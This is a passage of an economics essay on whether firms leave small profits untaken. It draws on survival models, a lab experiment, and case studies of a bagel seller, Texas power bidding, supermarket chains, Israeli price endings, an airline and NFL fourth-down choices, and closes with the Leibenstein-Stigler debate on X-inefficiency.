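Dutta and Radner model a firm with a reserve of capital that rises and falls with its earnings, which are positive on average but uncertain. If the reserve reaches zero, the firm fails. They define profit as the expected present value of the money the firm pays out, because a firm that kept everything it earned would never benefit its investors. An entrepreneur who maximizes profit must therefore decide when to pay out money and when to keep it.

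A dollar paid out today is worth one dollar, but a dollar kept in the firm is worth more when the reserve is low, because it may prevent bankruptcy. As the reserve grows, bankruptcy becomes less likely and each extra dollar kept is worth less. At some finite level, keeping another dollar is worth no more than paying it out. The best policy is to pay out nothing until the reserve reaches that level, then pay out any excess.

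The reserve of a maximizing firm therefore never rises above a fixed ceiling. Each time the reserve reaches the ceiling, a run of losses could wipe it out before it recovers. The chance of this may be small, but it doesn't shrink as the firm gets older. If the firm had a 1 percent chance of failing each decade, it would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 0.004 percent chance of lasting 10,000. The firm is certain to fail eventually, and Dutta and Radner prove that the expected time until it does is finite. The entrepreneur is still right to limit the reserve, because a larger one would cost investors more in delayed payments than it would save them by postponing bankruptcy.

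Now suppose that a firm pays out a constant amount each year that is less than its average earnings. Its reserve tends to grow without limit, so the danger fades. When earnings vary in the same way from year to year, the chance that the firm never fails is

1 − exp[−2(m − w)y/s],

where m is average yearly earnings, w is the yearly payout, y is the starting reserve and s is the variance of yearly earnings. For example, a firm might start with $50 million and earn $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million. If it pays out $8 million a year, it has an 86 percent chance of surviving forever. If it pays out $9 million, the chance falls to 63 percent, and if it pays out all $10 million, it will certainly fail. At a payout of $8 million, once the reserve has grown to $150 million, the chance that the firm will ever fail is only about 0.25 percent.

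Investors may be willing to fund such a non-maximizing firm. Suppose they require expected payouts worth $1.20 today for each dollar invested, and the firm could generate $1.50. A maximizing entrepreneur would take the other 30 cents as income. Another entrepreneur could leave that money in the firm as a buffer, and the investors would still get their $1.20. Dutta and Radner show that entrepreneurs have this choice whenever the best firms can earn more than investors require, which they consider the normal case.

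As new firms keep entering, maximizers become a negligible share of all firms. For example, if 90 maximizers start up each year and last 50 years on average, their number settles at around 4,500. If one non-maximizer a year starts up and survives forever, these permanent firms will outnumber the maximizers after about 4,500 years. Selection against maximizers may be as slow as selection on small margins.

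The result could be weaker if anyone could copy the best technology at once and without limit, because investors would then never need to fund a firm that doesn't maximize. Outsiders might also buy a company that has accumulated too much capital and replace its management. A count of firms can also be misleading. Dutta and Radner mention a model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive come to dominate in number, but the few remaining maximizers hold most of the wealth.

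The result also doesn't favor firms that ignore small gains. Holding back money from its owners helps a firm survive, and a saving gives it more to hold back. In the earlier example, if the firm that pays out $8 million raised its average earnings by 1 percent, to $10.1 million, and kept the extra money, its chance of surviving forever would rise from 86.5 to 87.8 percent. An entrepreneur who cared only about survival would therefore have a reason to look for such savings. Paying out too little and overlooking ways to earn more are both departures from profit maximization, but in Dutta and Radner's model only the first helps a firm survive.

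### People who hold too much cash

Ryan Oprea turned Dutta and Radner's model into a laboratory game in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (2014). Each subject played 40 rounds, running a firm whose cash started at 40 points. Five times a second, the cash moved randomly up or down by a fixed step, with upward moves slightly more likely. Before each round, the subject set a ceiling, and the computer paid them any cash above it. A firm that ran out of cash was bankrupt for the rest of the round. Each round ended at a random moment, and subjects earned money only from the cash they had been paid by then.

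Oprea compared two versions of the game. In both, a ceiling of 7 points maximized expected earnings, so a maximizer would immediately withdraw 33 of the 40 points. A firm with this ceiling usually survived the round in the first version, but only 15 percent of the time in the second. Subjects in the first version moved decisively toward the 7-point ceiling. Those in the second kept setting their ceilings too high, when they would have earned more by withdrawing the extra cash.

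Ordinary caution about money can't explain the hoarding. Money in the account was still at risk, while withdrawn money was safe, so someone who disliked uncertain earnings should have chosen a ceiling below 7. Oprea adds in a supplement to the paper that in the low-survival version, a ceiling that was too low cost very little, while one that was too high cost much more. Someone who came close to maximizing earnings would therefore have had more room to err on the low side, but almost nobody set a ceiling that was too low.

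Seeing more results per round didn't eliminate the bias. Oprea had 23 people choose one ceiling for four separate accounts, so they saw four results per round. At the best ceiling, about 11, at least one account would survive about 80 percent of the time. In the last five of the 50 rounds, the median choice was 23, compared with 24.5 among 11 people who managed one account each. In other sessions, 159 people could change their ceilings during a round. Most settled near their group's best ceiling when a firm using it was likely to survive. When such a firm was likely to fail, groups whose best ceilings were about 11 and 22 chose similar ceilings, far above both.

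Subjects who went bankrupt started the next round with another 40 points, so selection didn't cause this behavior. People apparently treated survival as a goal in itself, although they had been told that only withdrawals counted. The subjects were individuals playing for modest sums, and they could easily have misjudged the best ceiling, because solving the game takes advanced mathematics. But they consistently erred toward survival, and subjects in the high-survival version found the best ceiling without solving any equations. The experiment doesn't show how much cash real companies hold or why.

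### What the models leave to measurement

In these models, a firm that ignores small gains can survive indefinitely under some conditions, while under others a more profitable rival will replace it. The outcome in a given industry depends on how large and lasting the differences in return are, how much of their profits firms reinvest, how strongly luck affects their growth, and how close prices are to costs. Theory can't supply these quantities, but economists have measured some of them, along with what happens to badly run firms when competition increases.

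A firm's survival is weak evidence of how it handles small gains. A company with comfortable margins could miss a saving worth 1 percent of its profit every year for a century without falling far behind, and a careful rival could go bankrupt after a few bad years.

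## Prices, bids and other choices compared with the most profitable ones

Economists can test for missed gains more directly by studying one decision a firm makes repeatedly, such as the price of a product or the size of a delivery. They estimate how much profit each possible choice would have made, then calculate how much more the firm would have made with the most profitable one.

Finding the most profitable price requires estimates of marginal cost and of the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is e at every price, the most profitable price is the marginal cost times e/(e − 1). A firm should therefore charge 1.5 times its marginal cost if the elasticity is 3, and twice its marginal cost if the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity at the current price is below 1, the price is too low whatever the cost, because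 a higher price would bring in more revenue from fewer units.

The calculation can make a sensible firm look careless. The economist may leave out a cost, or measure how customers respond within a week when the firm cares about their response over a year. The economist also knows how things turned out, which the firm did not know when it made the choice.

### A bagel seller's quantities and prices

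The test is unusually easy for a business that Paul Feldman started in the Washington, D.C., area in 1984. He delivered bagels and donuts to offices, where workers helped themselves and left their payment in a wooden box. One of his employees collected the money and leftovers later that day. *An Economist Sells Bagels* (Levitt 2006) analyzes 13 years of Feldman's records, covering 80,731 deliveries.

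The marginal cost of a bagel was its wholesale price. Feldman had done graduate work in economics at MIT and worked as an economist for more than 20 years. He made the decisions and kept the profit, so a conflict of interest between owner and manager cannot explain any gain he missed.

Before each delivery, Feldman decided how many bagels to bring. At offices that took only bagels, the posted price averaged 78 cents and customers paid about 91 percent of what they owed, so he received about 71 cents for each bagel they ate. Each bagel cost him 24.4 cents, so the last one in a delivery would break even if somebody ate it 34.5 percent of the time. Somebody ate it 36 percent of the time, so its expected profit was 1.1 cents. Bringing one more bagel per delivery would have lost him about 6 cents on average.

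Levitt tried to improve on these choices with a statistical model that predicted when an office would run out. No model he built from past deliveries alone beat Feldman. A model that started from Feldman's choices and adjusted them would have added less than $2,000 from bagels and about $1,500 from donuts over the whole period.

Feldman did much worse on prices, which he changed only four times.

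| Product and year | Old price | New price | Levitt's estimate of the best price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel, 1993 | $0.60 | $0.75 | $1.32 |
| Bagel, 1998 | $0.75 | $0.85 | $1.37 |
| Bagel, 2003 | $0.85 | $1.00 | $1.71 |
| Donut, 2005 | $0.50 | $0.60 | $1.19 |

In 1993, the price of a bagel rose by a quarter and customers ate only 8 percent fewer. Profit was about 17 percent higher the month after the increase than the month before, and rose 4 to 10 percent after each of the other increases. Levitt estimates that low prices cost Feldman about 30 percent of his profit, or $25,000 a year, roughly a hundred times as much as his errors in quantity.

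Feldman was cautious about raising prices because he feared that it would annoy customers and make them less honest. The share of the posted price that they paid did fall after each increase, from 91.4 to 88.8 percent the first time. After reading a draft of the study, he added that his weekly delivery was a kind of party, where people chatted while they waited for the food. He thought the party would end if his prices came close to a shop's.

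Levitt's profit figures already allow for the missing payments. He also checked whether price increases drove customers away later. Over the six months after an increase, offices did not drop the service any faster than before, and profit was about $57 a day higher, although the gain shrank in the last three months. This is good evidence that Feldman charged too little. The amount of profit he gave up is less certain, because Levitt assumed that demand follows a straight line and extended that line far beyond the prices Feldman had tried. The 1993 data could not show whether sales would have collapsed at $1.20.

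Changing the labels on the boxes took time, but not $25,000 worth a year. Levitt attributes the missed profit to ignorance. Feldman could see from each day's leftovers whether he had brought too many bagels, and he missed only a few hundred dollars a year by bringing the wrong quantities. He got almost no feedback on whether his prices were right, and he missed about $25,000 a year on them. He told Levitt that he had never seriously considered experimenting with the price.

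### Power companies in a Texas auction

Unlike a one-man case, the Texas electricity market can show whether bigger businesses do better, because about 35 sellers of very different sizes made the same kind of decision every hour. *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) measured how well they made these decisions between September 2001 and January 2003.

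The companies sold most of their power in advance through private contracts. Because demand never matched these plans exactly, the grid operator ran an auction to cover the difference, which was 2 to 5 percent of all power. Each company submitted a schedule of up to 40 points, showing how much it would raise or cut its production at each price. The operator then set one price for all the trades it needed.

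A power company can profit from cutting production as well as from raising it. If its plant costs $28 per megawatt-hour to run and the market price is $20, the company can turn the plant down, buy power to meet its contracts and save $8. Guadalupe Power Partners had a unit that cost $28 to run, but on one evening that Hortaçsu and Puller plotted, it offered to cut production only once the price fell to $11 and to raise it only once the price reached $33.

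To find the best bids, Hortaçsu and Puller calculated each plant's running cost from its fuel use and the price of fuel. They then used rivals' actual bids to work out each company's most profitable price and quantity for each level of demand. A company's best bid also depends on how much power it has already promised to its customers, which is secret. They inferred this amount from the point where the company's bid equaled its marginal cost. To do so, they had to assume only that companies want a higher price when selling and a lower one when buying.

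They scored each company on a scale from 0 percent (staying out of the auction) to 100 percent (bidding perfectly). The figures below are averages for the early-evening hour they studied.

| Company | Possible gain per hour | Actual gain per hour | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $4,333 | $3,422 | 79 percent |
| TXU | $3,159 | $1,243 | 39 percent |
| Central Power and Light | $2,407 | $185 | 8 percent |
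| Guadalupe Power Partners | $2,380 | $140 | 6 percent |
| Calpine | $2,214 | $820 | 37 percent |
| City of San Antonio | $1,241 | $290 | 23 percent |
| Brownsville | $343 | $173 | 50 percent |
| Denton | $31 | $11 | 35 percent |

Most companies, like Guadalupe, asked too much for extra power and offered too little for cuts, so the operator rarely called on them. Two companies would have done better not to take part.

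Companies could have come close to perfect bidding with the information they had at the time. Traders could see the market's combined bids after two days and subtract their own to work out what their rivals had offered. Hortaçsu and Puller tested a simple rule that assumed rivals would repeat their bids from three days earlier. It would have earned companies $1,193 an hour on average, compared with $1,204 for perfect bidding. The companies' scores depend somewhat on technical choices. For example, another way of handling the steps in rivals' bids lowers Reliant's score from 79 to 70 percent, but a change of that size would still leave a company that scored 6 percent with a very low score.

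Companies with more at stake generally bid better. Among those that did their own bidding, every extra 100 megawatts a company could profitably sell was associated with a score about 9 percentage points higher. Hortaçsu and Puller think decision cost is the main reason. A market participant told them that even a simple trading desk would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. The running cost alone is $114 for every hour of the year, far more than Denton could have gained.

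This explanation is less convincing for Guadalupe, which missed about $2,240 in that one hour. That would come to about $430,000 a year over the roughly 190 weekdays when the grid was uncongested. If five hours of the day had been equally profitable, a trading desk would have repaid its setup cost in under three years. Other hours were probably worth less, since early evening is a busy time, so it is a close call whether a desk would have been worth its cost. Guadalupe's managers may have compared the costs and stayed out on purpose.

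Some evidence also points to ignorance. Several bidders said they lacked the resources to analyze their past bids and thought the study would be useful. Scores improved by about 10 percentage points a year, which is slow for a decision that came up every hour. Unlike Feldman, these companies got frequent results, but each result showed only what a bid had earned, not what a better bid would have earned. Agency conflict has less support, because city-owned utilities did no worse than investor-owned ones of similar size.

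In a follow-up, *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) tried to explain the differences between companies by how far each one thought ahead. In their model, a level-0 company doesn't think about its rivals at all. A level-1 company chooses its best bid assuming all its rivals are at level 0, and a level-2 company assumes its rivals are at level 0 or 1. Size was again the best predictor of a company's level, but its managers' education also mattered. If cost were the only obstacle to bidding well, managers' education should make little difference, unless it lowers the cost of working out good bids.

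A two-month outage at a nuclear plant, which gave the remaining sellers more power over the price, provided a check on the model. Companies that the model placed at high levels changed their bids to use that power, and companies at low levels did not. The follow-up did not find substantial learning in the market's early years, so the improvement in the original study may have been modest or confined to some measures.

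The auction was a small part of most of these companies' trading. Hortaçsu and Puller calculate that if the companies had traded perfectly everywhere else, their overall performance would have averaged about 80 percent of the maximum. A company might reasonably have assigned its best traders to the private contracts, which accounted for most of the power traded.

### One price in every supermarket

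Supermarket chains have much more to gain from better prices, and they already employ people to set them. Yet *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2017) found that most American chains charge almost the same prices in rich and poor areas. Its main data cover 1,365 products in 9,415 food stores from 2006 to 2014.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow first had to estimate how strongly each store's customers respond to prices. Simply comparing prices and sales could mislead, because a store might cut a price in a week when demand was unusual for some other reason. They therefore relied on price changes that the same chain made at the same time in other cities, which were unlikely to be a response to conditions near the store.

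Customers in poorer areas were more sensitive to prices. In a typical chain, a store near the more sensitive end of the range had an elasticity of 2.81, and one near the other end had an elasticity of 2.22. The most profitable price is e/(e − 1) times marginal cost, where e is the elasticity. That is about 1.55 times marginal cost at the first store and 1.82 times at the second, a difference of 17 percent. The actual difference in prices averaged 0.4 percent.

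Even that may overstate the link between prices and local income. The data record the average price customers paid in each week, from Sunday to Saturday. If a chain cuts a price everywhere on a Wednesday, shoppers in poorer areas buy more of the product after the cut, so their average price for the week is lower even though every store charged the same price each day. When DellaVigna and Gentzkow used one large grocer's own records to correct for this, the link almost disappeared.

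They estimate that the median chain could earn $16.1 million more each year, or 1.6 percent of its revenue, by setting the best price in each store. The 2017 draft put the loss at 7 to 9 percent of profit, according to NBER's *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains* (2018). The 2019 revision uses revenue instead, because calculating profit requires guessing each store's fixed costs, such as rent. With fixed costs based on an earlier study of supermarket margins, the revised loss for the median chain is 11.7 percent of profit. The gain therefore did not shrink between versions, and though small relative to sales, it is substantial relative to profit.

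#### Whether the model is right

DellaVigna and Gentzkow tested their model in several ways. Wholesale costs, which make up about three-quarters of a store's costs, hardly vary from place to place. The model also predicts price differences between chains well. When the most profitable price under the model is 10 percent higher for one chain than for another, the actual difference is about 8 percent. Between stores in the same chain, the actual difference is less than 1 percent. If the model's estimates of how shoppers respond to prices were badly wrong, its predictions should have failed in both comparisons.

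Takeovers made it possible to measure how shoppers respond to lasting price changes. When 114 stores changed owners, their prices jumped to the new chain's levels and stayed there. Shoppers responded less to these changes than to weekly ones, with an average elasticity of 1.4 instead of 2.0. But the stores whose customers responded most to weekly changes were generally also those whose customers responded most to lasting ones.

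The size of the loss is uncertain. An elasticity of 2.5 implies that a chain should keep 40 percent of each sale after paying its marginal cost, but the supermarket study that DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite found a gross margin of 25 percent. Shoppers may respond more strongly to a store's overall prices than to the price of one product, because they can take all their shopping elsewhere. If this raised both elasticities in the example by 1.5, to 4.31 and 3.72, the margin would fall to about 25 percent and the most profitable prices would differ by only 5 percent. The lost profit would shrink proportionally more than the price difference, because it is a second-order loss. The chains' actual spread of 0.4 percent would still be much too narrow.

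Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (2019), in *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*, defend the chains on different grounds. They used data on 17,184 stores to estimate demand for 2,000 brands. They found that stores in the same chain had much more similar customers than stores in different chains within the same local market. They also found that a chain could not easily tell its stores apart statistically with the data it had. On this view, a manager who set a separate price for each store would often be reacting to noise.

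The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hitsch and colleagues explain why a chain might charge the same price in two stores across town, but DellaVigna and Gentzkow found nearly the same uniformity between stores in distant markets with very different incomes. A chain could also adjust its prices without a precise estimate for every product in every store, by raising or lowering all of a store's prices by one percentage based on local income. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's results suggest that even this crude scheme would bring a large gain.

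#### Why the chains left the money

The chains were already changing thousands of prices a week, so the physical cost of changing prices can't have stopped them from charging different prices in different stores. Some managers worried that doing so would hurt their brand. Asda, a British supermarket chain, told regulators that abandoning its national prices would be "commercial suicide." DellaVigna and Gentzkow doubt that concern for the brand is the main reason. Few shoppers in Akron know what a store in Milwaukee charges, and the most profitable prices would mostly mean discounts for poorer customers. Grocery chains that sell gasoline also vary its price from store to store without an outcry.

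The people they interviewed more often described inertia. A consultant said that when computers made sophisticated pricing possible in the 1990s, companies had to choose whether to improve their sales and promotions or to vary prices across stores, and they chose promotions. Agency conflict could also discourage flexible prices, because other teams in a company might bear the costs and get little of the benefit, and a manager who tried them might take most of the blame for a failure but only some of the credit for a success. Chains also rarely experimented, which left most people ignorant of how large the gain could be.

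A former executive at a national retailer agreed that uniform prices were probably a missed opportunity, but added that there were "many other missed opportunities and this may be one of the smaller ones." If so, changing the prices would have taken managers' attention away from better opportunities. That would be a good reason to postpone the change for a year or two, but it is a less convincing reason to forgo $16 million a year for nine years.

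The differences between chains still give some support to the decision-cost explanation. Chains with more dollars to gain varied their prices more, while the percentage gain made little difference. This fits a roughly fixed cost of changing the system better than it fits a near-maximizer that tolerates losing a fixed share of profit. Most of that cost may come from persuading people, since the software for a simple scheme would be cheap by comparison.

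### When Israel banned prices ending in 99

In the supermarket and electricity studies, a firm had to do something new to collect the gain. A reform in Israel removed this complication by forcing shops to choose new prices. *Firms Have Partial Knowledge* (2025), a brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute (BFI), summarizes Avner Strulov-Shlain's study of the reform.

Shoppers pay too much attention to the leftmost digit of a price, so 4.99 seems much cheaper than 5.00. Israel's shekel is divided into 100 agorot, and the country had withdrawn its 1- and 5-agorot coins before 2014, according to Chicago Booth Review's *A Lesson from Israel About Postpenny Pricing* (2026). From January 1, 2014, prices had to be multiples of 10 agorot. Before this reform, about 45 percent of Israeli supermarket prices ended in 99 and almost none ended in 00. A shop that had charged 4.99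 could now charge 4.90 or 5.00.

A shop that understood why a price of 4.99 worked would usually have chosen 4.90. About 40 percent of prices moved to endings of 90, but 20 percent moved to 00, even though charging 5.00 instead of 4.90 reduced sales by 5 to 9 percent.

The effect on profit was much smaller. Strulov-Shlain estimates that bad endings initially cost shops about 0.75 percentage points of profit. Suppose a product costs the shop 3 shekels, so it earns 1.90 on each sale at 4.90 and 2.00 at 5.00. Profit falls by about 2 percent if the higher price reduces sales by 7 percent, and stays the same if sales fall by 5 percent. Whether 5.00 was a mistake for a particular product therefore depends on its margin, which an outside observer could get wrong.

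The shops' later choices suggest that Strulov-Shlain was right about most products. The share of prices ending in 00 fell from 20 percent to between 5 and 8 percent within a year, and to about 3 percent by 2018–2019. Chicago Booth Review reports that products that started at a round price were 15 times as likely to end up at a price ending in 90 as to stay where they were. Some chains switched many prices abruptly, perhaps because someone had noticed the pattern. After a year, the shops' prices were closer to the most profitable ones than they had been before the reform.

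Decision cost explains little here, because every shop had to replace its 99-endings anyway and a label reading 4.90 costs no more than one reading 5.00. Managers also had no obvious personal reason to prefer round prices. The shops had been following a rule without knowing why it worked, so they didn't know how to adapt it. Satisficing may explain why they had never found out. Prices ending in 99 were good enough, and nobody had a reason to try alternatives until the law ruled out 99-endings.

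Strulov-Shlain's earlier research on dollar prices found the same partial understanding. Customers reacted to a one-cent increase to a round price as if it were 15 to 25 cents. Companies had noticed this effect but greatly underestimated it, setting prices as if customers saw the increase as only 1.5 to 3 cents, according to Chicago Booth Review's account of a 2019 draft.

The Israeli shops recovered a gain worth less than 1 percent of profit within about a year, while American chains passed up a larger one for at least nine years. The Israeli shops had a simpler problem because they used both price endings at the same time and could compare sales directly. A chain that charges uniform prices has no such evidence of how different prices would affect sales.

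### An airline whose departments set fares together

Airlines change fares constantly and have detailed records of how passengers respond. In *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2024) studied data and internal models from a large American airline. They found that its fares were not those a single profit-maximizing decision-maker would set, but could be explained by several departments each supplying one input to a pricing rule.

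According to an earlier abstract of *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, the airline used consistently biased forecasts and ignored the effect of one fare on demand for its other tickets, and its departments failed to allow properly for each other's errors.

Correcting one department's errors would have changed the outcome very little. Suppose an airline's forecasters overestimate demand and the fares on its list are too low. If the airline corrected only the forecasts, its pricing system would still have to choose from fares that are too low, and if it corrected only the fares, the inflated forecasts would lead the system to pick the wrong ones. Either correction alone might add $500,000 a year, while both together might add $10 million. A department that checked only its own work would find the smaller gain and could reasonably decide that other work mattered more.

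An organization that always took gains above a modest threshold could still miss a large one if getting it required several changes at once, none of which looked worthwhile alone. This complicates any test of whether firms act on small gains.

All four readings are at least partly plausible here. Dividing a hard problem among specialists makes decisions take less effort, and no airline could set millions of fares by solving everything at once. The departments may not have known about one another's biases, and if the airline judged each department by its own results, they would have had little incentive to look for them. The idea that the whole airline was content with its profits fits worst, because the errors came from particular teams and tools.

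Hortaçsu and colleagues also warn that an economist who saw only the fares, and assumed that a single decision-maker had set them to maximize profit, would draw the wrong conclusions about the airline's customers and market power. They estimate that better coordination would lower fares for leisure travelers, raise them significantly for business travelers, and reduce the total benefit to the airline and its passengers.

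### Football teams on fourth down

Professional sports teams try to win games, a goal that is easier to measure than profit, and anyone can watch their decisions. In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. If it falls short on fourth down, the other team gets the ball where the play ended. Teams therefore usually kick on fourth down, either to try for 3 points or to send the ball far down the field.

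The economist David Romer tested this habit in *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006). He used three seasons of National Football League games to estimate the average value, in points, of having the ball at each place on the field. He could then compare kicking with trying to gain the remaining yards. Because teams rarely tried, he estimated their chances of success from similar plays on third down.

Suppose a team is two yards from scoring a touchdown, which is usually worth 7 points. A kick is almost certain to earn 3 points. Trying for a touchdown succeeds about three times in seven, so it also earns about 3 points on average. But if it fails, the opponents start right next to their own goal line, where they are likely to do badly. Trying for the touchdown is therefore better, yet teams nearly always kicked.

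In the situations where Romer's estimates favored an attempt, teams kicked about nine times out of ten. He calculated that a typical team would win about one more game every three seasons by making better choices. That gain is small, since a team then played 48 games in three seasons, but it would have required no new players or equipment.

Romer's estimates are averages, and a coach may know that his players are tired or that the opponents are unusually strong. But such knowledge should sometimes favor an attempt and sometimes a kick, so it can't easily explain why teams erred so consistently in one direction. Romer left open whether coaches misjudged the odds or cared about something besides winning. A coach draws much more criticism for a gamble that fails on national television than for a conventional kick.

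Massey and Thaler found that football teams also consistently overvalue the top picks in the annual draft of new players, a result that Hortaçsu and colleagues note in their study of electricity bidding. Baseball teams long neglected a statistic that measures how often a batter reaches base, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow compare to the supermarkets' uniform prices.

Teams went for it on roughly one in eight fourth downs in the early 2000s and one in five in the early 2020s, by which time most employed analysts to estimate the odds. Much of the increase came more than a decade after Romer published his results. Anyone could have read his calculation throughout that time, so the delay is more consistent with coaches fearing blame or distrusting the numbers than with the gain being hard or expensive to find.

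## Productivity gaps and what happens when competition increases

To look for waste that a study of one price or one play would miss, economists compare whole plants that make the same product and track what happens to them when a strong rival appears. If costs fall within a few years without new machinery, the plants could probably have cut them sooner.

### Leibenstein's comparison

In the mid-1960s, economists who studied inefficiency mostly looked at prices. When a monopoly or a tariff raises a product's price, people buy less of it, and workers and machines move to less valuable uses. Leibenstein collected seven estimates of how much this misallocation cost whole economies. Six were below 0.2 percent of national product, and the seventh was an upper limit of 1 percent on what Britain could gain from freer trade with Europe. He gave little weight to a much higher estimate for Chile, 9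 to 15 percent, because it relied on personal impressions and extreme assumptions.

These losses are small for the same reason that a slightly wrong price costs a firm little. Suppose monopolies make half of a country's output and charge 20 percent more than competitors would, so they sell 30 percent less. The loss is about half the price gap times the fall in sales, or ½ × 0.20 × 0.30, which is 3 percent of the monopolies' output and 1.5 percent of the country's. With a price gap of 8 percent, which Leibenstein thought closer to the truth, the country would lose only about a quarter of 1 percent of its output.

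Even a small amount of waste inside a firm causes a proportional loss. If weak competition raised costs by 0.3 percent in a third of all industries, the loss would be 0.1 percent of output, as large as most of the estimates for misallocation.

Leibenstein thought the true figure was far higher. His main evidence came from teams of advisers that the International Labour Organization sent to factories in seven countries, including India, Burma and Israel. The advisers rearranged workshops, changed working methods and reduced waste, without adding capital. The labor needed per unit fell by 5 percent at a Thai cigarette maker and by 83 percent in one operation at an Indian engineering firm, and reductions above 25 percent were common. Leibenstein also described two Egyptian oil refineries less than half a mile apart. For many years, one had nearly double the labor productivity of the other. The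 less productive refinery began to improve quickly when new managers took over the same workforce.

He called this evidence "spotty" and acknowledged that the firms might be unusual. For each country, he had usually copied only the first three entries and the last one from a longer table. Many entries cover a single operation, such as assembling chairs, so the savings for a whole company would have been smaller.

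Some advisers returned a year or more later and found evidence that is harder to dismiss: factories in India and Pakistan had gone back to their old methods. Other managers kept an improvement in one part of a plant but never extended it to the rest. Leibenstein (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled reading many reports of managers who heard about apparently costless improvements and never made them. The ILO teams thought many of these managers were too busy with sales and finance to pay attention to the factory floor.

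Leibenstein's paper also describes a plant that did take small gains. The Swedish steelworks at Horndal received no new investment and only minimal maintenance, yet its output per hour of work rose by 2 percent a year. At that rate, output per hour would be 22 percent higher after ten years.

### Stigler's objection

George Stigler replied in 1976 that Leibenstein had overlooked some inputs. Suppose two farmers have identical land and equipment, and one grows more corn. Leibenstein would suspect the other of wasting some of his resources, while Stigler would look for an unmeasured input, such as knowledge of farming. Stigler wrote that "the producer is always at a production frontier" (quoted by Koskela, Ballard and Bølviken, 2023, in *Waste*), although one producer's frontier may be above another's. On this view, the extra corn is the return on the better farmer's knowledge, and the other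 farmer may have been right not to spend years acquiring that knowledge.

Stigler treated effort in a similar way. Israel Kirzner, in a comment in *Time, Uncertainty, and Disequilibrium* (1979), explains that for Stigler, people who could work harder but don't are choosing leisure. On this view, when workers at a steel plant take long breaks, their rest is part of the plant's output, and an economist who counts only the steel will call the plant wasteful. Stigler accepted that people make mistakes, but he argued that waste would not be a useful concept until economists had a theory of error.

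Leibenstein (1978), in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, argued that employees decide how hard and how carefully to work, because an employment contract usually specifies the pay precisely and the work only loosely, and that many of them don't maximize anything when they do. He denied that he was describing ignorance or mistakes. He had already objected that "maximize" means little if economists define utility so broadly that all behavior maximizes it.

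One of Leibenstein's ideas weakens this reply. In his chapter of *Time, Uncertainty, and Disequilibrium*, he proposed that people stay in "inert areas" because the psychological burden of changing their habits outweighs the benefit. He considered this a departure from maximization, since a maximizer would have no such burden. But Stigler could have added it to his list of uncounted inputs.

Kirzner agreed with Stigler about effort but thought that real errors were common. People sometimes miss an opportunity they could have noticed without any trouble, because it never occurs to them to look.

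The two sides never agreed on a test. Perelman (2011) writes in *Retrospectives* that Stigler mostly won over other economists through "brilliance and bluster." Frantz (2012) replied in *Letter to the Editor from Roger Frantz* that more than 190 studies since the early 1970s had results consistent with Leibenstein's theory. That count can't settle the dispute, because Stigler also expected similar-looking firms to differ.

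### What would decide between them

According to Stigler, when a plant raises its output without new inputs, someone must give up something they value about as much as the extra output. A researcher could look for that loss in longer hours, more injuries, more resignations, or the extra pay workers would demand to accept the change. Suppose the change earns the owners $1 million a year, and employees would accept it for $100,000. If nothing prevented them from making a deal, it is hard to explain the earlier, lower output as a sensible choice of leisure over production.

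An episode in Leibenstein's 1966 paper comes close to this test. Experiments during and after the First World War showed that total output often rose when employers shortened the working day, for example from ten hours to eight. Workers gained free time and employers gained output, so workers on the ten-hour day weren't trading output for leisure. They may have disliked the faster pace of the shorter day, but unions campaigned for shorter hours. An employer could have tried shorter hours in a single workshop for a few months, which weakens Stigler's possible reply that employers lacked knowledge that was expensive to acquire. Governments paid for most of the research, and unions and legislation brought about the change.

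The factories that abandoned the ILO's methods are a less clear case. Their managers knew the methods and had already gone through the disruption of adopting them. But the methods may have needed constant supervision, and nobody measured how much work that took.

The dispute matters less for owners than for economic theory. Stigler attributes much of what Leibenstein called waste to agency conflict, but owners still earn less profit than they could.

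### How much plants differ

Leibenstein had only scattered cases, but economists have since gained access to detailed records of production at thousands of plants. They usually compare total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from all its measured inputs together. If a plant makes output Y from capital K, labor L and materials M, its productivity A is often calculated as

A = Y / (Kᵃ Lᵇ Mᶜ),

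where a, b and c are the percentages by which output rises when each input rises by 1 percent. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, compared American manufacturing plants within narrowly defined industries. He ranked the plants in each industry by productivity and found that a plant at the 90th percentile made on average 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Hsieh and Klenow found ratios above 5 in China and India.

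About 60 to 80 percent of a plant's productivity advantage, measured in logarithms, carries over to the next year. At that rate, a plant that started 92 percent ahead would be only 5 to 24 percent ahead after five years. The true gaps probably last longer, because random errors in the yearly figures make plants appear to change places more than they do.

Productivity calculated this way is a residual, so it includes everything that affects output but isn't in the data. Stigler would expect to find his missing inputs there, including skill. Fox and Smeets (2011), in *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, added workers' schooling, experience and pay to data on Danish firms. The ratio of productivity at the 90th percentile to productivity at the 10th fell from 3.27 to 2.68, so these measures of skill explained a modest part of the gap.

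Output is also hard to measure. Most records give a plant's revenue instead of the quantity it made, so a plant that charges high prices because it has no local rivals looks productive. Using revenue can also hide differences in productivity, since efficient plants often charge less. Syverson reports that gaps are even larger in studies that measure physical quantities.

Researchers also need values for a, b and c, which they often infer from each input's share of costs by assuming that plants minimize their costs. This resembles the problem with inferring a firm's costs from its prices, but here the assumption doesn't rule out finding waste, because a plant could use labor, machines and materials in sensible proportions and still use too much of all of them.

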